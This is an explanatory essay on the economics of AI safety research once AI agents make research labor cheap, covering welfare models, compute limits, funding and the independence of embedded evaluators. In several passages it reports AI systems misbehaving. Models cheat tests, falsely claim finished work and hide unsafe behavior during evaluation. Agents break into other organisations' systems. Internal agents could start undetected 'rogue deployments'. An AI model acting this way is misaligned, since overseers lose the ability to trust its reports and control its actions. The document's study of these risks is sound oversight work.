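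The next three examples use invented numbers. In each, the stakes are 100 units and the internalized share θ is 0.1. If a unit is $1 billion, the stakes could be the expected harm from a 2% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, and the developer counts $10 billion of that harm as its own.

### When returns run out

Suppose every unit of research on a single danger removes the same fraction of the harm that is left, so that $100e^{-R}$ remains after $R$ units. The first unit removes 63 of the 100, the second 23 and the third 9. If a unit costs $c$, society and the developer want to minimize different totals:

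$$\text{society: } 100e^{-R} + cR \qquad \text{developer: } 10e^{-R} + cR$$

Society does best if research continues until the remaining harm has fallen to $c$. The developer counts only a tenth of the harm, so it stops when the remaining harm is $10c$. The welfare loss in the table is how much higher the sum of harm and research cost is because the developer decides when to stop.

| Cost of a unit | Units the developer buys | Units worth buying | Harm the developer leaves | Harm left at the best level | Welfare loss |
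|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1.6 | 100 | 20 | 47.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

When a unit of research costs 20, the first dollar spent saves society $5 but saves the developer only 50 cents, so the developer does none. Jones's model has a similar cutoff. At the lower prices, the developer always stops 2.3 units short of the social optimum, because it gets only a tenth of the benefit and 2.3 units of research cut the remaining harm to a tenth. The harm those missing units would have removed shrinks as the price falls, from 9 units at a cost of 1 to 0.9 at a cost of 0.1.

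So if returns run out, cheap labor nearly closes the gap, even though the developer still leaves ten times as much harm as it should. But this depends on θ. Once the developer does some research, the loss is

$$c\left(\frac{1}{\theta} - 1 + \ln\theta\right)$$

With θ at 0.1, the part in brackets is 6.7, so at a cost of 0.1 the loss is 0.67. For extinction, the owners of a company worth $1.62 trillion would count at most about 0.05% of the harm to Americans. With stakes of 100 units, they would count at most about 0.05 units, which is less than the cost of 0.1, so the developer would do no research and the loss would be about 99 units. The cost would have to fall roughly another 300-fold to bring the loss down to 0.67.

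### When returns continue

One danger cannot supply benefits forever, but new AI systems may keep bringing new dangers. Suppose $R$ units of research are worth $2S\sqrt{R}$, where $S$ is still 100. Each further unit is then worth $S/\sqrt{R}$, which falls slowly and never reaches zero. The two stopping points are

$$R_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{S}{c}\right)^2, \qquad R_{\text{developer}} = \left(\frac{\theta S}{c}\right)^2$$

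The developer therefore does θ², or 1%, of the right amount of research at every price. It stops when another dollar of research would still bring society ten dollars. Reducing that return to one dollar would take a hundred times as much research, because the return is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of research.

| Cost of a unit | Units the developer buys | Units worth buying | Welfare loss |
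|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 25 | 405 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 8,100 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The loss, which is the benefit society misses, is $(1-\theta)^2S^2/c$, so it grows as labor gets cheaper. When the cost falls from 20 to 0.1, the developer does 40,000 times as much research, but the loss still grows 200-fold. Society is still better off than before because it gets the extra research.

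These losses are larger than the original stakes because the formula doesn't cap the benefit. Real research can't remove more harm than exists, so the example fits only while new dangers keep appearing. Fixing one known fault in a chatbot probably resembles the first example, while keeping each new generation of AI under control may be closer to this one. Nobody has measured how fast the returns to safety research as a whole diminish.

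### When the same agents could do capability work

So far the developer has paid for research in money. But an agent that can do safety research can usually do capability research too, so the main thing a developer gives up by using it for safety is the capability work it would otherwise do.

Suppose a developer has $K$ agents and assigns $L$ of them to safety. Their work is worth $S\ln L$ to society, of which the developer counts the share θ. The other agents do capability work worth $A\ln(K-L)$ to the developer. The best split for the developer is

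$$\frac{L}{K} = \frac{\theta S}{A + \theta S}$$

If $A$ is 90, the developer assigns 10% of its agents to safety. A planner who counted all of $S$ would assign 100/190, or about 53%. These shares don't depend on the number of agents. With 100 agents, the developer assigns 10 to safety, while the planner would assign about 53. With a million, the developer assigns 100,000, while the planner would assign about 526,000.

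With logarithmic returns, doubling the agents on a task adds the same benefit whether there were ten or ten thousand before. A larger workforce therefore gives the developer no reason to change the split, and the welfare loss stays at about 108 units regardless of the amount of labor.

The planner's share of 53% is based on the assumption that capability work is worth as much to society as to the developer. If it were worth four times as much to society, roughly the ratio of social to private returns that Lucking and colleagues found for research in general, the right share would be 22%. If half its value to the developer came from taking rivals' customers, the right share would be 69%. The share should also be higher than 53% if capability work made a catastrophe more likely.

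Even when an agent's time is cheap, a developer can give up a lot by diverting it from capability work to safety work. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for their agents. If an hour of capability work by the same agent is worth $40 to a developer, using that hour for safety work means giving up $40. Better agents don't solve this problem, because they are usually better at capability work too.

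Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how expensive diversion can be. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent about $2.4 billion on computing for its customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, almost $7 for every dollar. It also told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. A safety project that used $1 million of computing could therefore have displaced nearly $7 million in sales. (That is an average, and the next customer in line would probably have paid less.)

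Even so, at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing went to training, research and internal use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, infers that Anthropic values computing for research above what customers would pay for it. The reason, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In the formula, $A$ is very large.

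Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't disclose what the company spends on safety research. It acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. By the company's own count, safety used 6% of its research computing in one week in July. If the formula explained that figure, the right share would be 39% with a θ of 10% and 61% with a θ of 4%. These are rough illustrations, since some of the 6% was probably commercially worthwhile because it improved products, and nobody knows whether the returns are logarithmic.

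### Computing power that stays scarce

Cheap AI agents do not lower the cost of every other research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four inputs that could hold back AI research once agents do much of the labor: human labor for tasks agents still cannot do, computing power to run the agents, computing power for experiments, and computing power to train new models.

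Even if agents cost nothing, their experiments would need computing power. Chen and colleagues' experiments were cheap because the models were small, but experiments on the largest models cost far more.

It is unclear how far extra labor can make up for scarce computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek balanced the two between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more research computing per employee. Companies that substitute one input for the other this readily could probably manage with much more labor and little extra computing.

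But the largest models also grew, so an experiment near their scale became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to about zero. If that is right, ten times as many researchers with the same number of large experiments would make no more progress.

Neither estimate is firm. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption determines the number of large experiments, which the second estimate depends on. Whitfill and Wu also studied AI research in general, and safety research may differ.

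Safety research varies widely in how much computing it needs. An agent can work on a proof, or plan how to supervise another agent, without training anything. But Anthropic researchers mapping the concepts inside one of the company's models thought finding them all would take much more computing than training the model had. So cheap labor will probably expand theory and small experiments first, and a developer that measures its safety effort in agent-hours could miss a shortage of large experiments.

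### Faster capability progress

Agents that speed up capability research also shorten the time available for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if a race doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of AI is the most capable for only half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to use it before something more dangerous replaces it. Competition also draws people and AI agents away from safety work and into capability work, so less safety labor is available in the time that remains.

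The table shows some possibilities for a developer that starts with 1,000 agents on safety research and has a new generation of AI every 12 months.

| Change | Agents on safety | Months per generation | Agent-months of safety research per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
| Ten times the labor, same pace | 10,000 | 12 | 120,000 |
| Ten times the labor, three times the pace | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
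| Ten times the labor, ten times the pace | 10,000 | 1.2 | 12,000 |
| Ten times the labor and pace, half the share for safety | 5,000 | 1.2 | 6,000 |

If safety research labor and the pace of new model generations both rise tenfold, each generation gets the same amount of safety research as before. Scarce computing could therefore help safety if it slows capability research more than safety research. But counting agent-months probably overstates how much safety research gets done, because some tests have to run for weeks to catch behavior that appears only over long periods, and people can't check results ten times as fast.

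Faster progress can also increase the harm AI could do. In the example in which returns run out, suppose cheap agents cut the cost of a unit of research from 20 to 1 but also lead to AI that could do three times as much harm. If the owners can lose no more than before, θ falls to 3.3%. The developer then leaves 30 units of harm instead of 10, and the welfare loss is 25.6 instead of 6.7. The loss was 47.8 before the agents arrived, so the faster progress would cancel nearly half of the improvement from cheaper research.

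Slowing down carries its own risk, which Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes in his model. In it, a developer divides its computing between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%) over 18 months, and the chance that people lose control of AI is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. Part of the risk comes with each increase in capability, no matter how slowly the developer makes it. The rest builds up for as long as a dangerous AI system is in use, so a slower developer is exposed to it for longer.

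With Gan's numbers, slowing capability research reduces the danger, because the extra time for safety research outweighs the longer exposure. Computing power that the developer moves to safety from capability research therefore reduces the danger by 25% more than computing power it moves from serving customers. But if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, slowing capability research would by itself add more danger than it removed.

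A small share of a growing total doesn't help much in this model. Computing doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share is eight times as much computing after 18 months, but Gan assumes that safety knowledge depends on the share, not the amount. Nearly tripling the share, to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only about 36% and lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. For the same cost to customers, the developer could lower it to 51% by doing most of the extra safety work early, when more of the danger still lies ahead. A less pessimistic assumption about how safety research scales would make a constant share look better.

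### Whether developers will put AI to work on alignment

AI can speed up both capability research and safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is most frightened by scenarios in which capability research speeds up enormously while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. Suppose a developer has 900 people working on capabilities and 100 on safety. If it adds 90,000 AI agents to capabilities and none to safety, safety's share of the workforce falls from 10% to about 0.1%. Safety research has to be automated too just to maintain its share.

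Carlsmith suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. That is probably easier than making a superintelligence safe, and such AI could then help with the harder problem. But a developer could build such AI and still fail, because it had too little time left or gave the work too little computing power, staff or money. Carlsmith considers these failures extremely serious and says he has no clever answer to them. He therefore still wants developers to be able to hold back capabilities when necessary.

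This is a good argument that automated safety labor would be valuable to the world, but it does not show that a developer would choose to provide it.

Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, thinks developers probably won't use human-level AI for alignment research, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind both plan to use AI to help align its more powerful successors. He points out that developers already employ many human researchers and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment, and he expects them to treat human-level AI the same way. He also expects that when the leading developer reaches human-level AI, its closest rival will be at most a few months behind, and the leader will argue, as some companies do today, that it has to keep advancing to stay competitive.

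Developers could reply that today's AI is far from dangerous, and that they will change their priorities when the danger is close. Dickens would find this easier to believe if they were less reckless now. Under the formula for dividing agents, whether their priorities change depends on how much the value of capability work grows along with the stakes $S$. If the stakes grew tenfold and capability work became no more valuable, the developer's safety share would rise from 10% to 53%. If capability work also became ten times as valuable, the share would stay at 10%. Anthropic's plan to have AI build better AI suggests that capability work will become much more valuable as the danger grows.

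The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Developers paused some work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so visible danger can change their priorities for a few weeks. Anthropic's July figures suggest that safety made up a larger share of the research done by AI than of the company's research as a whole, which is somewhat better than Dickens predicted. But safety was still only 12% of the research done by AI, and that figure comes from a single week.

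One commenter on Dickens's post replied that a constant share might be enough. If a developer always spends 5% of its resources on alignment, that share buys more capable researchers as the problem gets harder. Whether they keep up depends on how fast alignment gets harder compared with capability research. The commenter also thought safety research was limited more by labor than by computing, so abundant cheap labor would help it more than capability research. Alignment research might also be mostly finished once developers found a method that kept working as models grew, whereas they can always look for a better algorithm.

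If solutions do last, the share of labor spent on safety could fall without increasing harm. Suppose returns to safety research run out as in the first example, each agent does one unit of research, and capability work is worth $90\ln(K-L)$ to the developer as before. A developer with 100 agents puts 2.4% of its labor into safety and leaves 9.2 units of harm. With 1,000 agents, it puts in 0.5% and leaves 0.9 units.

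Dickens accepted that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be. He agreed that lasting solutions probably exist, but worried that developers would build superintelligence before anyone found them. He noticed that the point about labor contradicts Anthropic, which has said it needs frontier models for its safety research. If Anthropic is right, the research will need more computing power as models grow. Some safety work clearly needs the newest models and some doesn't, so the dispute is partly about which kind will matter.

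Another commenter raised the possibly more serious problem that developers might pay only for alignment research that removes an obstacle to capabilities. In that case, a larger AI workforce would quickly fix the faults that slow down other work or annoy customers. However cheap the labor became, it would never get to dangers that don't hurt the developer until a catastrophe happens, so the underprovision argument would apply to AI agents as it does to people.

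Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who argues that alignment research "is simply capabilities research". He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers fix one small problem after another without a grand theory of why planes crash. If he is right, developers will do much of the necessary research for profit. In the example with 10% of agents on safety, the share would double to 20% if half of each agent's safety work also advanced capabilities.

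Decker's comparison to aviation fits many everyday faults but not extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it the way engineers learned from plane crashes. Even if the same research addressed both problems, developers would still choose the projects that helped their products most.

### Outside funders

A foundation has no capability research to give up, so it can buy agents' labor at the market price. Wen and colleagues' agents cost roughly $22.50 an hour, including computing. At that rate, $100 million would buy 4.4 million hours, or about 2,200 years of full-time work. The same money would buy about 330 years of work from human researchers at $150 an hour, not counting the cost of experiments. Agents could relieve the shortage of people that grantmakers now complain about, at least for work that agents do well and that somebody has time to check.

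A foundation may also have to pay for more than the shortfall. In the example where returns run out and a unit costs 1, the developer buys 2.3 units of research and society needs 4.6. If a foundation bought 2.3 units of the same research and published the results, the developer could stop buying any, and the total would stay at 2.3. To reach 4.6, the foundation would have to pay for all of it. It can avoid this by choosing work that the developer would never have funded.

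Chips for this research should be available for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. But their share is growing and may be much larger within a few years.

The best models are harder to get. Gan notes that Anthropic has told investors it sometimes limits a new model's initial availability so that its safety measures can keep up. Anthropic had also limited what its strongest model could do in AI research, which kept that model out of Kirgis and colleagues' study. Such limits are reasonable because an agent that can do alignment research for a foundation can also do capability research for a careless company.

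Outsiders can still do a lot without the newest models. Chen and colleagues' experiments, for instance, needed only open models, which anybody can download. But studying how the newest model deceives its supervisors requires access to that model, and often to its weights. Even a delay in access that seems short could rule out this kind of work. If each model is the most capable for six months and outsiders get access after three, they have three months to study it before a better one replaces it. If development becomes twice as fast and the delay stays the same, the next model arrives just as they get access.

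A foundation could offer to pay for early access to new models. A developer short of computing power would compare the offer with what its customers would pay and what its own researchers could do with the same chips. Outside funders may therefore face much the same opportunity cost as the developer for the most useful models.

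## Trusted evaluation when safety research is abundant

A foundation that bought 2,200 years of AI agents' labor would still have to determine which results were right. It would need *trusted evaluation*, a check of a safety claim by a party whose competence and independence others have reason to rely on. If agents make research cheap but people still have to check it, evaluation becomes the scarce input.

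### What checking does to the price

A $100,000 project might spend $30,000 on people to check the results. If agents did everything else for free, the project would still cost $30,000, so they could save at most 70%. The same budget would then cover just over three times as many projects, however good the agents became, but those projects would need just over three times as many checkers. If competition for qualified checkers doubled their pay, the saving would fall to 40%.

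The cost of checking limits how much cheaper research can narrow the gap between what developers fund and what is worth funding. In the earlier example where returns run out, the welfare loss falls from 47.8 to 0.67 as the cost of a unit of research drops from 20 to 0.1. But if 30% of the original cost is checking at human prices, the unit cost can't fall below 6. The loss is then still about 40, so making the rest of the research labor free removes only about a sixth of the original loss.

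### A larger pile of findings

Cheap labor can also make passing a check weaker evidence that a finding is sound. Suppose researchers produce 1,000 findings, of which 100 are sound, and a check passes 90% of sound findings and 10% of unsound ones. Half of the findings that pass are sound. If agents then raise output to 10,000 findings without adding any sound ones, that share falls to about 8%.

| | 1,000 findings | 10,000 findings |
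|---|---|---|
| Sound findings that pass | 90 | 90 |
| Unsound findings that pass | 90 | 990 |
| Share of passing findings that are sound | 50% | 8% |

The check is as accurate as before, but there are now eleven times as many unsound findings for each sound one. At $1,000 a check, each sound finding that passes now costs about $111,000, up from about $11,000. For half of the passing findings to be sound again, the check would have to pass fewer than 1% of unsound ones.

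This is an extreme case. If the extra findings were as good as the original ones, 1,000 of the 10,000 would be sound, and half of those that passed would still be sound. But when an attempt costs almost nothing, ideas that are unlikely to work become worth trying, so the share of sound findings will probably fall somewhat.

Assuming that a check catches 90% of errors may also be too optimistic for claims about AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings tested.

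### Showing that a hazard is absent

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes two differences between safety research and ordinary AI research. First, a researcher can prove that a model is able to break into a computer by letting it do so, but proving that it never will, whatever anyone asks of it, requires evidence about situations nobody has tried. Second, ordinary research reports average performance, while safety research has to limit the worst case. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent for most purposes, but not if the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

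A standard result in statistics gives an idea of how much evidence this takes. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each test, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

3,000 tests without a failure justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same confidence that it is below 1 in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. By contrast, a single success shows that an ability exists.

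Even 3 million clean tests would be enough only if they resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both. Navaie points out that an advanced model might hide unsafe behavior during evaluation, a problem that engineers who certify aircraft do not face. Those engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose such a number for AI, because nobody has the accident records to support one, but he thinks the evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is worse and harder to reverse.

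Outside checks on alignment research already seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. The sample is tiny and Navaie was the only rater, but even the upper bound of his 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is 28%.

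### Convincing assessments that are wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, explains how a program of automated research could go wrong without any agent meaning harm. In its scenario, a developer's current AI agents work with human researchers to align the next generation. The work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agents and they help to assess their successors, so each assessment depends on the ones before it.

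The paper focuses on the risk that such a program produces an assessment that looks convincing and survives review but is wrong. It sets aside two other ways the program could fail: the agents could sabotage it, or nobody might find a way to align the next generation, although people would at least know about the second failure.

Researchers can't directly measure whether a powerful AI system is safe, because that would mean releasing it into situations where it could do serious harm. They rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call this assessment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

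Combining the evidence from many papers is also difficult. Suppose ten papers all conclude that the new agents are safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 1 in 10 billion. But if all ten relied on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory had a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they were all wrong could be 5%. An assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if nobody had made a mistake in any single paper. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

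Human researchers make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" that does not exist. Later experiments and theories corrected this error, as usually happens in science. An overconfident safety assessment may not be corrected in time, because the error could go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones. Training agents to satisfy human judges leaves the errors those judges miss. Agents also make mistakes no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers with far more papers to read will check each one less carefully, and some arguments about very advanced AI may be too hard for anyone to follow.

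These are reasons to expect hidden errors, but the paper does not measure how common those errors are. Its evidence from existing models concerns errors that people found. When given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. The authors accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Better agents may also make fewer mistakes, but that would help only if the remaining mistakes did not become harder to spot at the same rate.

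### Checks that don't need people

One reply is that much research is easy to check, and an abundance of such research is mostly good. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, and an agent can rerun another researcher's experiment from the published code. In the example with 10,000 findings, a mechanical check that passed only 0.1% of the unsound ones would let through about 10 of them along with the 90 sound ones, so about 90% of the findings that passed would be sound.

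A mechanical check covers only part of a safety claim. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions without confirming that a real AI system satisfies them. Rerunning an honesty test can confirm the score, but someone still has to decide whether the test measures honesty.

Other AI systems might make some of those judgments, and evaluators already use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. In 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had six days on site and too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"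 doesn't look independent at all* (2026), their report said the AI agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. AI checkers may be better at finding suspicious passages in a huge record than at explaining what happened.

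Using several AI checkers helps a great deal if they make different mistakes. The table shows the results for the 10,000 findings when a second, equally accurate checker reviews everything the first one passed.

| Second checker | Sound findings that pass both | Unsound findings that pass both | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Repeats half of the first checker's approvals of unsound findings | 81 | 495 | 14% |
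| Is a copy that makes identical mistakes | 90 | 990 | 8% |

A third independent checker would raise the sound share to 88%, while a hundred identical copies would leave it at 8%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors will be correlated because they share weights, training data and training methods. If they are right, the number of AI checkers is a poor measure of how much checking has been done. A model from a different developer should help, though probably less than it might seem, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods.

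Researchers may need few resources to measure how closely the errors match. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. Researchers could give several AI checkers the same planted errors and count how many every checker missed. The result would apply only to errors that someone had thought to plant.

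*Debate* is a more ambitious proposal, in which two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one disputed step. This works best when each step is either valid or invalid. A safety assessment instead relies on many uncertain, interdependent pieces of evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing version of debate can combine them properly.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

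In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof explained what happens in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep them. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left and pay $4,000. Good cars go unsold, even though buyers would have paid the owners' price if they could have identified them.

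The same could happen to safety research. Suppose a sound finding is worth $300,000 to a foundation, and a careful team can produce one for $100,000. If half of the findings that pass a check are sound, the foundation will pay up to $150,000 for each, which covers the careful team's costs. If 8% are sound, it will pay only about $25,000. The careful team stops, while anyone who produces careless findings for a few hundred dollars carries on. The share of sound findings then falls further until the foundation stops buying, so cheap research would have reduced the amount of good research.

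Akerlof described several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee against catastrophe is worth little from a company that couldn't pay the damages. A brand name helps if buyers eventually learn the quality of what each seller sold them, but they may not learn that a safety method fails against a very capable model until it is too late to matter. The remaining option is certification by outsiders, as with licences.

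Buyers who rely on certification still have to judge the quality of the evaluators. Careless evaluators charge less than careful ones and cause developers less trouble. Willingness to turn down work is one of the few signs of quality that outsiders can see, because an evaluator that only wanted to please its clients would find something to write. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the company declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

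### Published and confidential results

Once an evaluator publishes its findings, governments, insurers, customers and rival developers can all use them without paying. If twenty such organisations would each gain $200,000 from an evaluation that costs $1 million, it is worth $4 million to them together, but none would pay for it alone. Published evaluation is therefore a public good too, and the argument that safety research is underprovided also applies to evaluating that research.

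Confidential evaluation is an exception, because the developer that pays for it also controls who benefits. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that an attack combining these flaws with a trick on the AI agent worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The company would have wanted to know about them even if nobody else found out.

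But a confidential result can't reassure outsiders, and partial publication may mislead them. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluator's test. If its developer hires five evaluators whose tests are independent, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. If the developer can publish that pass and keep the other results private, a published pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Readers need to know how many evaluations took place and who decided which ones to publish.

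An evaluator can publish its verdict and withhold details that would help criminals. Readers then have to take the verdict on trust, so the evaluator's independence matters more when it has to withhold more.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to METR, its supporters include foundations, individuals and the AI Security Institute, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept large amounts of free model use from them. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers.

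The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't need fees from developers. Its access to their models depends on agreements that OpenAI describes as voluntary. According to TMCnet, OpenAI let the institute test versions of its models with some safeguards removed and gave it internal policy documents. Tests of whether the models would help someone make biological weapons led to more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. A regulator with legal powers could require that access, but the institute needs developers to keep agreeing to it.

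The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), another non-profit, has a policy similar to METR's. It took no payment for auditing Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free model use from several of the companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI pays some assessors in money or subsidized computing power and says that payment never depends on what they find, according to Stan Ventures' summary of its policy.

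Anthropic went further in September 2026 when it chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to fund the work directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that, at minimum, an independent evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, take rewards that depend on its findings, or have other significant business with the developer. Accenture appears to fail the last condition because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

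Accenture could still do good work, and it has a reputation with thousands of other clients to protect. But a reader of a favourable report couldn't tell whether Accenture had found nothing wrong or had held back to avoid upsetting a business partner. Even an honest evaluator is much less useful to the public when it has an obvious reason to be lenient.

Refusing fees removes only one source of pressure. A developer displeased with METR can still refuse it access next time, and METR can't assess internal models it can't see. Access and free model use can therefore give developers leverage over METR, as fees would. Personal connections may also matter more than money in a field this small. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

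METR's published record suggests that this pressure has not stopped it from publishing unfavorable findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers its examination of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge. It had also judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report lacked adequate support, and Anthropic still gave it more access later in the year. But the public can't know which questions evaluators avoided to stay on good terms with the companies, because it sees only what they publish.

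### The embedded evaluators

Most outside tests of AI models happen shortly before release. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for longer and can look at how the company trains and uses its models. Dario Amodei promised on September 12, 2026 that Anthropic would accept such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

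Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

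On October 15, Anthropic announced terms that gave one evaluator, METR, close to what Amodei had promised, and gave other evaluators less. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

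OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. The table compares the main terms, using Reuters' reports for Anthropic and the announcements Zvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
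| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developer | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
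| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced in detail |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Assessors can't read the company's internal chat, as Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. Zvi adds that none of the four projects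 checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

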